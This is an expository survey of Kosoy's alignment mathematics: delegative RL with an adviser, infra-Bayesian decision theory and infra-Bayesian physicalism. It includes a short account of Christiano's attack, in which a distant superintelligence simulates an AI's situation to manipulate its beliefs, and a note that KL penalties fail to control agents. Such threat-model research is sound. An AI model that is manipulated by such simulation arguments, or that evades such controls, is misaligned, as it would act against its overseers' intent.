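The most substantial criticism in the comments came from the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor. Among other things, she objected to the goal of finding agents that do nearly as well as possible in every environment of a class. She argued that an agent can achieve this where it can safely experiment, but not when it has to steer a civilisation. Kosoy had suggested that humanity avoids traps mainly because it lives in a fairly favourable environment, where a small group can hardly ruin everything. Taylor replied that people avoid traps by thinking. For example, they restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and they don't start nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence.

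Kosoy answered that by learning she meant any way of doing well in an initially unknown environment, including thinking. She wanted to describe mathematically a world in which agents can learn enough to recognise a trap before they reach it. Taylor then raised a problem with posterior sampling. If an agent gives a 5 per cent probability to a hypothesis under which nuclear war is a good idea, it will draw that hypothesis, and start a war, in 5 per cent of its learning periods. Kosoy expected the agent to rule the hypothesis out first, because the agent's initial, peaceful policy would do worse than the hypothesis allowed. This was a guess about an algorithm she hadn't yet specified. There is a firmer reply for an agent with an adviser. It would see that the adviser never starts a nuclear war under the agent's other hypotheses, so it would delegate to the adviser.

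Kosoy also asked Taylor about the two-button panel. Since no agent can learn both environments, she wanted to know which assumption should exclude one of them. Taylor would exclude neither, and would instead give up on near-optimality in every environment and build something more like AIXI. Kosoy objected for two reasons. First, exact Bayesian planning is intractable even for a few small MDPs, whereas posterior sampling approximates it with little computation when there are no traps. Second, a Bayesian agent can be paranoid, like AIXI with the dogmatic prior, which may never lift its left arm for fear that this could send it to hell. Kosoy believed that rationality includes some optimism, and noted that early experimenters with electricity couldn't have proved that they wouldn't destroy the world.

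They came somewhat closer to agreement in the end. Taylor agreed that the success of any simple prior in our universe needs explaining, though she thought that evolution, which tries many priors, explains why animals have a good one. She did not object to studying favourable environments, but she would not consider an algorithm safe if it worked only in them, because she doubted that our world is one. Her objection still stands. The 2017 theorems do not assume a favourable world, but they do assume an adviser who already knows the dangers. In the outline, Kosoy admits that this moves the difficulty elsewhere, since humanity as a whole has never had an adviser.

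Taylor also objected that an adviser working with an AI would have to understand what the AI is doing to avoid catastrophic actions. If the AI hands over control halfway through building a nuclear reactor, an adviser who knows nothing about reactors can hardly be expected to act sanely. Kosoy agreed that people who behave sensibly on their own may still be lost when they take over someone else's plan, because they can't see the reasoning behind it.

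Her remedy was to have the adviser write down their reasoning in a diary as they go. The diary counts as part of the environment, and the agent can read it and write in it. Since the agent does only what the adviser might have done, it has to keep a diary too. An adviser wouldn't build a reactor without first reading an explanation of reactors, so the agent wouldn't either. Taylor thought this was essentially the same as demanding that the AI be transparent. Kosoy agreed it could be called that, but saw an advantage in getting transparency from the delegation rule rather than from a separate technique. She added the diary to the outline, credited the discussion with Taylor, and called for a formal analysis. That analysis would have to deal with wrong explanations that convince the adviser, which no condition in the 2017 theorems excludes.

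### The adviser after 2018

The outline lists further problems with DRL. The adviser must be ready to take over at any moment, which is impossible if the AI acts many times a second, and grouping rounds into longer blocks would make the regret bound exponentially worse. The theorems also assume that an action has the same effects whoever takes it. Kosoy first worked on the bound's dependence on the number of hypotheses, $N$. In August 2018 she published *Entropic regret I*, the first in a series that aimed to replace $N$ with two finer measures, the entropy of the prior and a dimension that reflects how hard the hypotheses are to tell apart. By November, in *Dimensional regret without resets*, she had a bound of this type for agents that learn without resets, but only in environments without traps. Extending it to DRL remained a goal, and the bound in the 2019 paper still depends on $N$.

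From 2020 her main published work was on infra-Bayesianism, but she kept the concern that had motivated the adviser. Byrnes describes a later desideratum of hers, the "Hippocratic principle", and a type of algorithm meant to satisfy it.

Developers now routinely use a related form of caution when they train language models by reinforcement learning: they penalize the model for straying from a base model that predicts text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a penalty does not reliably control an agent when the base model is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do. This result doesn't directly refute DRL, because Kosoy's agent doesn't rely on a penalty. It hands control to the adviser whenever, under any hypothesis it still holds, the adviser would never take the action it is considering. But it too has only a learned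 model of the adviser, and her theorem applies only while the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers.

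## The infra-Bayesianism sequences of 2020 and 2021

The 2018 outline proposed that an agent judge a policy by its worst case over a set of environments, but Kosoy had no good rule for revising such a set after an observation. In 2020 Appel, who posts as Diffractor, set out to write a short summary of Kosoy's scattered posts on the subject. While working through the details, they found that the mathematics didn't work. Kosoy then found a more general object that included the earlier ideas as special cases, and after five months the summary had grown into a theory, infra-Bayesianism. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), they write that the sequence wouldn't exist without both of them, and they credit Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems and Appel with writing everything up and fleshing out the proofs.

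Appel and Kosoy proved that an agent can hold beliefs of this kind, update them and act on them without departing from its earlier plans. They did not show that an agent can do this with a realistic amount of computation, or how fast it would learn. The regret bounds that bear on those questions came in 2024 and 2025.

### The main posts

- August 2020, the introduction: the aims of the theory, and the argument that sets of probability distributions are not enough.
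- 27 August 2020, on basic inframeasure theory: the definition of infradistributions, a proof that they have two equivalent forms, the update rule, and a counterpart of Bayes' theorem.
- 27 August 2020, *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*: the extension to agents that act, a proof that updating preserves plans, and a treatment of Newcomb's problem and its relatives.
- Between August 2020 and April 2021, *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory*, again a joint effort: a collection of further results, including some on KL-divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another.
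- 28 March 2021, on domain theory: infradistributions over domains, the ordered spaces that computer scientists use to model computation.
- 6 April 2021, on the "many faces" of infra-beliefs: translations between beliefs about the world as a whole and beliefs from the agent's point of view, and a cleaner account of the decision theory.

The posts are hard to read. adamShimi, who wrote the exposition *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021), found them very dense and too much like a textbook. Appel later found the August post on decision theory somewhat embarrassing because he had written it before the mathematics became elegant. According to a note now on the introduction, its notation is obsolete and newcomers should read Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead.

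### Why credal sets are not enough

Let $C$ be a credal set over some outcomes, and let $f$ give the utility of each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that plans for the worst case values $f$ at

$$\min_{\mu\in C}\mu(f),$$

where $\mu(f)$ is the expected value of $f$ under the distribution $\mu$. Appel and Kosoy call the imagined opponent who picks the worst distribution Murphy.

This works well until the agent observes something. Suppose it is about to see either red or blue. Blue pays 1. On red, the agent has to choose between a bet, which pays either 1 or 0, and a safe payment of 0.4. It considers two distributions possible and has no basis for giving either a probability. Under distribution 1, red has probability 0.2 and the bet always loses. Under distribution 2, red has probability 0.8 and the bet always wins. Before it sees the colour, its two plans have these expected utilities:

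| Plan for red | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Take the safe payment | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Mixtures of the two distributions fall between these values, so they don't affect the minimum. The agent plans to bet.

The agent then observes red. The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. The bet is now certain to lose under distribution 1 and win under distribution 2, so it guarantees 0, while the safe payment guarantees 0.4. The agent therefore drops its plan and takes the safe payment, even though the plan already accounted for this observation. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency.

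Bayes' rule has discarded two facts the plan relied on. One is that red was four times as probable under distribution 2. The agent can keep this fact by not rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1, but that alone doesn't help. The bet is then worth 0 under distribution 1 and 0.8 under distribution 2. The safe payment is worth 0.08 and 0.32, so it still has the higher minimum. Murphy has even more reason to pick distribution 1, because the low probability of red there shrinks every payoff after red.

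The other fact is that blue would have paid well under distribution 1, where it contributed 0.8 to the agent's expected utility, compared with 0.2 under distribution 2. If the agent adds these constants back, the bet is worth 0.8 under distribution 1 and 1 under distribution 2, while the safe payment is worth 0.88 and 0.52. These values match the table, so the agent still prefers the bet, because its worst case is 0.8 and the safe payment's is 0.52.

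Appel and Kosoy illustrate this with an agent that sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, but on heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the agent sees heads and updates each environment separately, it is indifferent, since either answer could earn 0 or 1. But its best plan was to say "tails" whatever happened, which guarantees an expected reward of 0.5, while naming the side that came up guarantees only 0.25. To choose correctly after seeing heads, the agent only needs to remember how much the tails outcome contributed to its expected reward, which was 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second.

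### Infradistributions

The agent has to remember a pair that Appel and Kosoy call an a-measure. The pair consists of a measure $m$, which is a probability distribution multiplied by a number $\lambda\ge 0$, and a constant $b\ge 0$ for utility gained elsewhere. In the example, distribution 1 becomes a mass of 0.2 on "the bet loses" with the constant 0.8, and distribution 2 becomes a mass of 0.8 on "the bet wins" with the constant 0.2. One can read $\lambda$ as how much the agent still cares about what happens under that distribution.

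A belief is now a set $B$ of such pairs, and Murphy picks the worst pair:

$$\mathbb{E}_B(f)=\inf_{(m,b)\in B}\big(m(f)+b\big).$$

Different sets can give the same value for every $f$, and then no choice the agent makes could distinguish them. To get one standard form, Appel and Kosoy add to the set every pair that never lowers the minimum. This brings in measures with negative parts. For example, a mass of $-0.3$ on some outcome $x$ with the constant 0.3 has the value $0.3-0.3f(x)$, which is never negative because $f(x)$ is at most 1. Adding such a pair to a member of the set therefore never gives Murphy a lower value to pick. The negative masses don't affect the minimum, because the pairs that determine it don't contain any.

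An infradistribution is a nonempty, closed and convex set of pairs that satisfies four further conditions:

- It already contains every pair that would leave all the values unchanged.
- Its minimal members, which determine the values, are a-measures.
- The value $\mathbb{E}_B(f)$ depends on $f$ in a uniformly continuous way.
- A utility of 0 everywhere has the value 0, and a utility of 1 everywhere has the value 1.

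Every credal set gives an infradistribution, whose minimal members all have $\lambda=1$ and $b=0$.

One can also forget the set and keep only the function $h$ that takes each $f$ to its value. This function is monotone, meaning that raising the utility of some outcomes never lowers the value. It is also concave, so for any $f$ and $f'$ and any $p$ between 0 and 1,

$$h\big(pf+(1-p)f'\big)\ \ge\ p\,h(f)+(1-p)\,h(f').$$

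Concavity means that hedging can raise the guaranteed expected payoff. Suppose the agent knows only that a binary digit is 1 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. A ticket that pays 1 if the digit is 1 guarantees an expected payoff of 0.2, and a ticket that pays 1 if the digit is 0 guarantees 0.4. Half of each ticket pays 0.5 whichever digit occurs, which is more than 0.3, the average of the two guarantees.

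Appel and Kosoy proved that the two forms are equivalent. Every function that is concave, monotone, uniformly continuous and normalised comes from exactly one infradistribution. The function for an ordinary probability distribution meets these conditions and is also linear. This is why so much of probability theory, including products, conditional distributions and priors, has a counterpart for infradistributions. Much of the groundwork already existed. Statisticians had long studied sets of distributions under the name of imprecise probability, and Shige Peng had written a book on nonlinear expectations. Appel and Kosoy learned of this work after reaching the same ideas independently.

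The constants and scaled measures also allow behaviour that no credal set produces. Suppose an agent has half a dollar, values money linearly, and can stake any part of it at even odds on a binary digit being 1. With a credal set, it does best to stake everything or nothing, because the guaranteed value changes in proportion to the stake. Kosoy's counterexample uses an infradistribution generated by two a-measures, a mass of 3 on the digit 0 and a mass of 1 on the digit 1. A stake of $s$ is worth the smaller of $3(\tfrac12-s)$ and $\tfrac12+s$, which is highest at a stake of a quarter of a dollar. A reader asked what such a belief could mean, since one can't say that the truth lies inside it. Kosoy answered that with a credal set, the agent is guaranteed a level of utility if the true distribution is in the set and has no guarantee otherwise. With a general infradistribution, the guaranteed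 amount varies with the true distribution, much as it does with the fuzzy models of the 2018 outline.

### The update rule and its precedent

Let $Z$ be the event the agent has observed, and let $g$ give the utility of outcomes where $Z$ doesn't happen. Write $f\star g$ for the function that equals $f$ on $Z$ and $g$ elsewhere. The updated value of $f$ is

$$h(f\mid Z,g)=\frac{h(f\star g)-h(0\star g)}{h(1\star g)-h(0\star g)}.$$

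For red in the example, $h(0\star g)$ is the value of getting nothing after red and 1 after blue, which is the smaller of 0.8 and 0.2. The value of getting 1 in either case is 1. The denominator is therefore $1-0.2=0.8$, and the two choices are worth

$$\frac{0.8-0.2}{0.8}=0.75\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.52-0.2}{0.8}=0.4.$$

The agent keeps to its plan. In terms of pairs, distribution 1 now has a mass of 0.25 and a constant of 0.75, while distribution 2 has a mass of 1 and a constant of 0. The agent still considers distribution 1, but its choice makes little difference under that distribution, so it no longer has reason to refuse the bet.

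If $h$ is an ordinary probability distribution, $g$ cancels and the formula becomes Bayes' rule. For other infradistributions, $g$ affects the update, so the agent has to know what it would have done, and how well it would have fared, if it had seen something else. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* treats this as a theoretical standard that real agents don't meet.

The denominator corresponds to the probability of the observation in Bayes' rule, but it measures the gap between the best and worst values the agent could still have. If the gap is zero, nothing the agent does after the observation can improve its guarantee, and the update fails just as Bayes' rule fails for an event of probability zero. Appel and Kosoy also proved a counterpart of Bayes' theorem for a prior over several infradistributions. The agent updates each one separately and reweights it by its denominator, so a hypothesis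 under which the agent's choices no longer matter gets zero weight.

In August 2020 Appel and Kosoy counted this consistent update rule among their main innovations. Kosoy later acknowledged that the rule was already in the literature. In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), Gilboa and Schmeidler define and axiomatise Bayesian update rules for non-additive probabilities, in which the probabilities of mutually exclusive events need not sum to the probability of their union. They also define maximum likelihood rules for sets of distributions, and show that the two approaches coincide for decision makers who can be described either way. According to Kosoy, their update is equivalent to the infra-Bayesian one, although they express beliefs as rankings of actions and use neither a-measures nor concave functions.

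*A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* equates the rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatised with one by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, and gives axioms for the competing practice of updating every distribution separately. That practice reversed the choice after red. A maximum likelihood rule would keep only distribution 2, which made red most probable, so it would also choose the bet, whose value would be 1 against 0.4 for the alternative.

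Kosoy now sees the novelty in combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning, and in the consequences for decision theory. She has also doubted that the agenda needed an update rule, since good learning algorithms seem to matter more in practice.

### Laws

So far the agent has only had beliefs about outcomes, but when it acts over time, those outcomes depend on its policy. An infra-Bayesian law is a map $\Theta$ that takes each policy $\pi$ to an infradistribution $\Theta(\pi)$ over histories, and the agent picks the policy with the highest value $\mathbb{E}_{\Theta(\pi)}(U)$. The first posts call these laws "belief functions".

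The 2018 outline had used sets of environments instead, but such sets contain redundant information. Suppose an agent chooses action 0 or 1, and its set contains one environment that always produces the result 0 and another that always produces 1. Adding a third environment that copies the agent's action does not change the law, because Murphy could already have arranged the same result for either action.

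Policies in these posts are deterministic. An agent can randomise only by using a random number generator in its environment. Appel and Kosoy see this as an advantage, because the generator may be biased, insecure or missing, and an agent that assumed it had a private source of perfect randomness couldn't represent those possibilities.

A law also has to satisfy several technical conditions, one of which limits how strongly the distant future can affect the present. Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly. The condition allows a predictor that fills the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box for the next hundred rounds, but not one that requires the agent to do so forever. With the second predictor, a change of plan for a round arbitrarily far in the future would leave the box empty today. Appel and Kosoy need this condition to prove that a best policy exists.

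*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that updating preserves an agent's preferences between plans. For any law, any utility function and any history the agent might observe, the agent prefers one continuation to another after updating exactly when it would have preferred, at the start, the complete plan containing the first to the complete plan containing the second. It therefore has no reason to restrict its later choices in advance.

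The post also uses the outline's definition of learnability, with laws in place of incomplete models. Appel and Kosoy proved that, as in the outline, an agent that plans optimally from a prior over a learnable collection of laws will learn that collection. The theorem gives no rate of learning, does not identify which collections are learnable, and assumes that the agent can compute an optimal policy.

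### Newcomb's problem as a law

In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the closed box depend on the player's policy rather than the player's actions. Suppose the large sum is worth 0.9, the small one is worth 0.1, and the predictor is always right. A law can represent this dependence directly by containing the history in which the closed box is full for the policy of taking only that box, and the history in which it is empty for the policy of taking both. The first policy is worth 0.9 and the second 0.1, so the agent takes only the closed box.

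The problem is harder to represent with ordinary environments, which respond to actions but can't inspect a policy. If the set contains two environments, one with the closed box full and one with it empty, Murphy always picks the one with the empty box, so the agent takes both boxes to be sure of at least 0.1. Appel and Kosoy fix this by building a prediction into each environment and adding an imaginary state called Nirvana, which has infinite reward and which the agent enters if it ever contradicts the prediction.

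| Agent's choice | Environment predicts one box | Environment predicts both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the closed box | 0.9 | Nirvana |
| Takes both boxes | Nirvana | 0.1 |

Murphy picks the environment that is worst for the agent, so it avoids Nirvana by picking the one with the correct prediction. The agent again compares 0.9 with 0.1. It never receives the infinite reward, which serves only to rule out false predictions.

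*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* generalises this to any set of environments that respond to the agent's policy, provided they satisfy a uniform version of the condition on distant effects. A policy is optimal under the resulting law exactly when it has the best worst-case expected utility over the set. If the set has only one member, the agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent sticks to the policy it would have chosen before it observed anything.

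The trick looked like a hack, and some readers said so. In the April 2021 post, Appel derived it from a more natural starting point, beliefs about the world as a whole in which the agent's policy is one fact among others. Converting these in the most obvious way into beliefs about what would follow from each policy produces the imaginary state of maximum utility, so it doesn't have to be added by hand.

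These results assume that the agent already has the right law for its problem. Appel and Kosoy concede that this is in a sense cheating, and that it would be more interesting to know whether an agent with a broad prior could learn such a law from repeated play.

### What pseudocausality excludes

The Nirvana trick doesn't work for every problem. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* calls a law causal if it comes from a set of environments, possibly with Nirvana, and pseudocausal if it is what remains of a causal law after removing every outcome that could lead to Nirvana. If a pseudocausal law allows a distribution over histories under one policy, it also allows that distribution under any other policy that would act the same way in all of those histories.

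The ordinary Newcomb problem meets this condition because an agent that takes one box and an agent that takes both never produce the same history. The condition fails in a variant where one box always holds $1 and the other is transparent. A perfect predictor puts $100 in the transparent box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. An agent that would take only the transparent box if it were full, but both boxes if it were empty, finds it full and gets $100. An agent that always takes both boxes finds the transparent box empty and gets $1.

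The history "the box is empty and the agent takes both" is possible for the agent that always takes both boxes. The other agent would also take both if it found the box empty, so pseudocausality requires that this history be possible for it too. Murphy then picks this history, and both policies guarantee only $1. Because of the false prediction, the other agent never sees a full box, which is the only situation in which it could have proved the predictor wrong.

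A small chance that the predictor fills the box by mistake solves the problem. An agent that it has wrongly classed as greedy will then sometimes see a full box, take only that one, and reach Nirvana. If the reward in Nirvana is infinite, any chance of this is enough to deter Murphy. Appel and Kosoy would rather make Nirvana worth a reward of 1 in every later round, which fits learning theory better, but then the chance has to be substantial.

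In reply to a reader, Appel worked through a case in which a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers a lift only if the driver expects to be paid on reaching the city. The driver predicts correctly 99 per cent of the time. Death has a utility of 0, surviving and paying 0.4, and surviving without paying 0.5. If the problem is represented directly as a law, paying is worth $0.99\times0.4=0.396$ and not paying $0.01\times0.5=0.005$. It can also be represented by two environments with built-in predictions, with Nirvana worth $N$. If the built-in prediction is that the traveller won't pay, a traveller who would pay reaches the city only 1 per cent of the time, so this environment is worth $0.01N$ to them. If $N$ is 100, that is 1, so Murphy picks the correct prediction and paying is worth 0.396. If $N$ is 1, it is 0.01, so Murphy picks the false prediction and paying is worth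 only 0.01. The traveller still pays, but by a margin of 0.005, and Appel notes that small changes to the problem would produce the wrong decision.

Perfect predictors cause trouble when the agent has to accept a loss in a good situation to make that situation possible, as the traveller does by paying, but not when it accepts a loss in a bad situation to make that situation impossible. The pseudocausal problems include counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a coin, asks the agent for money if it lands tails, and pays a large prize if it lands heads and the agent would have paid on tails. Appel later proved a more exact criterion for when a bounded Nirvana is enough. Roughly, the criterion allows a false prediction to have a large effect only if the agent has a comparably large chance, discounted for time, of reaching the situation where it can show the prediction was false.

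Pseudocausality is an optional restriction. Laws without it, which Appel and Kosoy call acausal, can represent the perfect predictor with the transparent box and lead the agent to the right choice. Describing such a law by environments requires allowing events whose probability is infinitely small but not zero.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

An infra-Bayesian agent applies the worst-case rule within each hypothesis, but it has a prior over many hypotheses. Kosoy explained this to a reader who had objected that in the worst case they would have a stroke in the next few seconds, and that they didn't choose policies on that basis. Under one of the agent's hypotheses, Kosoy replied, such a stroke is very improbable, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly. It assumes the worst only about things it can never learn about.

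Another reader asked about a gambler at a row of slot machines who might be killed by a meteor at any moment. Suppose the gambler assigns 95 per cent probability to the ordinary game, in which the best machine is worth 0.6 and another 0.3, and 5 per cent to the hypothesis that anything could happen. Under the second hypothesis, Murphy sends the meteor and both machines are worth 0. Weighted by these probabilities, the machines are worth 0.57 and 0.285, so the gambler chooses as if there were no meteor.

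The reader pointed out that some actions, such as saying goodbye to one's family, keep some value even when a meteor is coming. If the goodbye is worth 0.2 in the ordinary game and 0.1 when a meteor is coming, it is worth 0.195 overall, and the gambler still plays the best machine. That would change if the gambler couldn't assign a probability to the meteor at all, because the goodbye would guarantee 0.1 and the machines would guarantee nothing. Appel's defence therefore depends on the difference between assigning a small probability to a hypothesis that leaves much open and being unable to assign one at all. The defence is good but relies heavily on the prior, because an agent whose hypotheses never cover some regularity will go on treating it as hostile, even if it is harmless.

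Kosoy also argued that the Bayesian alternative isn't really available to an agent with limited computing power. One can defend a preference for simple hypotheses by assuming that the universe is simple. But such an agent can consider only hypotheses that are also easy to compute, so it would have to assume that the universe is both simple and easy to compute, which is false. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only the weaker assumption that the universe has some simple and easy-to-compute properties it can exploit.

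Kosoy said that Murphy should be hostile rather than kind because only the worst-case rule yields guarantees. If an agent learns a collection of laws and the true environment satisfies one of them, then over a long horizon the agent gets at least the utility that law guarantees. Kosoy was responding to a reader who suspected that this choice was unnecessary, since an agent that assumed the best case, and went to hell instead of Nirvana when it contradicted a prediction, would solve Newcomb's problem just as well. Kosoy agreed that it would.

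She added that virtually any desired guarantee can be expressed as a law, citing a theorem she hadn't yet published. Minimising the maximum regret, the familiar alternative to the worst-case rule, also reduces to that rule if the hypotheses may depend on the utility function.

None of this shows that a rational agent has to choose this way. Bayesians can appeal to theorems that derive expected utility from axioms about rational preference, and to the complete class theorem, by which, roughly, every policy worth considering is optimal for some prior. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* gives a counterpart of the complete class theorem for problems with finitely many states, observations and actions. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better in some state without doing worse in another. Appel and Kosoy sketch a proof that every Pareto-optimal policy is the best choice under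 some infradistribution. They take such a policy, score each rival by its smallest advantage over that policy across all states, and then normalise the scores. Before normalisation, every rival with different payoffs has a negative score.

They conjectured the stronger claim that an infradistribution can reproduce a whole ranking of policies, not only its top entry. The ranking must satisfy a convexity condition: if a policy does at least as well in every state as some mixture of policies that rank above a given policy $\pi$, it must also rank above $\pi$. Their proposed proof treats the ranking as a contour map and assigns heights to the contours so that the surface is concave, but they couldn't verify one of the conditions for doing this.

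Even the stronger result would show mainly that infradistributions are flexible enough to describe many sensible agents. The ordinary complete class theorem shows much the same for Bayesian agents if they may randomise between policies. Kosoy later conjectured that the worst-case rule has its own axiomatic basis. A proof would give the rule a justification closer to that of expected utility, whereas her 2021 argument appeals only to people who already want guarantees.

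## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and the alignment proposal built on it

The agents in the 2020 posts are still separate from their world, and their hypotheses describe only the actions they send to it and the observations they get back. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel let hypotheses describe the physical universe instead, with the agent as one of the programs that may be running in it. Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) has formal definitions and proofs, so far mostly for finite sets. Physicalist superimitation (PSI), Kosoy's alignment proposal based on IBP, is informal, and its argument for safety depends on an unproved conjecture and on theory that doesn't exist yet.

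### Simplicity as measured from the sensors

AIXI favours hypotheses with short programs, but each program has to produce AIXI's own observations. Physicists judge simplicity by the equations for particles and fields, which don't describe any particular agent's observations. To predict the pixels of its camera from these equations, an agent also needs what Kosoy and Appel call bridge rules, which specify where in the universe the agent is and how to translate between physical states and its observations and actions. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rules probably take more bits to describe than the laws of physics.

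Kosoy and Appel argue that a few hundred extra bits can matter far more when an agent has to act than when it only predicts. A learner with AIXI's prior needs only about a thousand bits' worth of wrong predictions to catch up with any thousand-bit predictor, so a few hundred more bits hardly affect prediction. But an agent that must find a binary password of $n$ digits by trial and error needs on the order of $2^n$ attempts, so ten more digits make the task about a thousand times longer.

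Measuring simplicity in terms of sensor readings also distorts what the agent believes. "Every pixel is black" is very short to describe in terms of the camera but very long in terms of atoms. For AIXI, a hypothesis on which the laws of physics change when every pixel goes black is therefore only slightly more complex than one on which they don't. Such an agent would be quite unsure what would happen if someone threw a towel over its camera. It also couldn't treat the fact that evolution explains its existence as evidence for evolution, because it takes its own existence for granted.

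The most dangerous consequence is Christiano's attack, in which the distant superintelligence Mu simulates an AI's situation on Earth. Mu can arrange its simulation so that the AI's place in it is very easy to specify. If that description is 500 bits shorter than the description of the AI's place on Earth, the AI starts out considering the simulation $2^{500}$ times more likely. The AI's observations can't correct this in time, because the simulation matches Earth until the crucial moment. Kosoy has written that this attack led her to formulate the whole problem.

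### Physical states and facts about computations

A hypothesis in IBP has three ingredients:

- A set $\Gamma$ of computational universes. Each one assigns an output to every program under consideration. Most of these assignments are wrong, but the agent can't run every program, so it doesn't know which one is right.
- A set $\Phi$ of physical states. Each hypothesis has its own set, so one can describe atoms and another tables and chairs.
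- A joint belief $\Theta$ about the computational universe and the physical state. It is a close relative of an infradistribution, written in terms of losses instead of utilities, so Murphy now picks the highest expected loss.

Kosoy and Appel separately represent what the universe computes by a subset $\alpha$ of $\Gamma$, which contains the computational universes compatible with everything physical. If all of them give 63 as the output of $7\times9$, the universe is running that computation. If their outputs differ, nothing physical depends on the answer. Marcus Ogren explains in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) that this would mean nobody has entered $7\times9$ into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

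The bridge transform turns a hypothesis $\Theta$ into beliefs about $\alpha$. The rule is simplest when $\Theta$ only lists which pairs of a computational universe $y$ and a physical state $x$ are possible. The transform then allows the combination $(y,\alpha,x)$ exactly when $y$ belongs to $\alpha$ and

$$(y',x)\ \text{is possible for every}\ y'\in\alpha.$$

In other words, one can swap the true computational universe for any other member of $\alpha$ without contradicting the physical state. The general definition extends this test to probabilities. For every function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to itself, one replaces each $y$ with $s(y)$, deletes any case where $s(y)$ falls outside $\alpha$, and checks that $\Theta$ allows what remains. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that they justify this definition mainly by its mathematical properties.

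### One program and a one-bit register

Suppose there is only one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the physical universe is a one-bit register. The agent doesn't know the output and can't assign probabilities to it. Under one hypothesis the register copies the output, and under the other it always reads 0.

| Hypothesis | Register reads | Outputs compatible with it | Allowed sets $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
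| Copies the output | 0 | 0 | {0} |
| Copies the output | 1 | 1 | {1} |
| Always reads 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | {0}, {1} or {0, 1} |

If the register copies the output, $\alpha$ always has a single member, so the universe is definitely running the program. If the register is constant, the transform allows $\alpha$ to contain both outputs, which would mean the program isn't running, but it also allows the smaller sets, so the program may be running.

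There are cases in between. Let $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ be the distributions of the register when the output is 0 and when it is 1. Kosoy and Appel proved that the highest probability the transform allows for "the program is not running" is

$$1-d_{TV}(\phi_0,\phi_1),$$

where the total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 1 for the copying register and 0 for the constant one. If the register copies the output with probability 0.7 and otherwise reads 0, the distance is 0.7, so the probability that the program is not running can be at most 0.3.

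The example also shows why the construction needs sets of distributions. If the agent were certain that the output is 0, only the output 0 would be compatible with the constant register, and the program would count as running even though nothing depends on it. Kosoy told a reader that with ordinary probability distributions, more or less every program is always running.

### Values and choices

Kosoy and Appel attach value to computations rather than physical states, because each hypothesis describes physical states in its own terms. With a utility function over physical states, someone who wants paperclips would need a translation from quantum fields to paperclips, which is another bridge rule with the same weaknesses. For a selfish agent, the relevant computations are its own program running on various histories. For an agent that wants diamonds, they are simulations of the physics that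 defines what a diamond is. Because all IBP agents have preferences over computations, one can ask whether an AI and a person want the same outcome even if their senses and actions differ.

To evaluate a policy $\pi$, the agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis in its prior, averages the results using the prior's probabilities, keeps only the possibilities in which its program behaves according to $\pi$, and takes the highest expected loss. It has to transform before it averages, because averaging first can hide the fact that the program is running. If a register copies the program's output under one hypothesis and reverses it under another, the program is running under both, but in an even mixture of the two the register is random and independent of the output.

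The agent is responsible for its action on a given history only if that history happened, meaning that the universe ran the agent's program at every earlier step. Without this condition, the agent would also be responsible for copies of itself with false memories, and it couldn't learn because it couldn't trust its memory. Kosoy and Appel called this part of the definition tentative.

As a check, they proved that IBP agrees with the older theory when the world consists of an agent and a separate environment, represented by a law that comes from an ordinary set of environments. In that case, a selfish IBP agent assigns each policy the same expected loss as an infra-Bayesian agent would. The result also holds when the agent has a computer, as long as the programs on it don't depend on the agent. It fails for problems like Newcomb's, because a simulation of the agent inside the predictor counts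 as a copy, whose losses matter to the agent.

The claims about the original problems rest on less formal arguments. An IBP agent doesn't need bridge rules, because it knows it is an instance of a particular program. A hypothesis in which the world depends on a towel over a camera would require a very contrived change to physics. Theories that explain the agent's existence gain influence over its choices, because its policy makes no difference where its program never runs. Mu's attack remains possible, but the simulation hypothesis no longer has an overwhelming initial advantage over the true one. Kosoy and Appel proved no regret bounds for IBP agents, so nobody has shown that these agents learn faster than AIXI-like ones, or even specified exactly what learning would mean for them.

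### The monotonicity principle

In the toy case, the constant register left it open whether the program was running. This has a strange effect on what an agent can want, as the worst-case losses show:

| The agent's loss | Copying register | Constant register |
|---|---|---|
| 0 if the program runs, 1 if it doesn't | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if the program runs, 0 if it doesn't | 1 | 1 |

An agent that wants the program to run has a reason to prefer the copying register, but one that wants it not to run has no reason to prefer either register, because Murphy can always suppose that the program is running somewhere the agent can't observe. Such an agent sees no benefit in switching off a simulation of someone in agony.

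The same holds for any hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel proved that whenever the bridge transform allows a set $\alpha$, it also allows every smaller set that still contains the true computational universe, and in a smaller set more facts about computations are settled. Replacing a loss function $L$ by

$$L'(y,\alpha)=\max_{y\in\alpha'\subseteq\alpha}L(y,\alpha')$$

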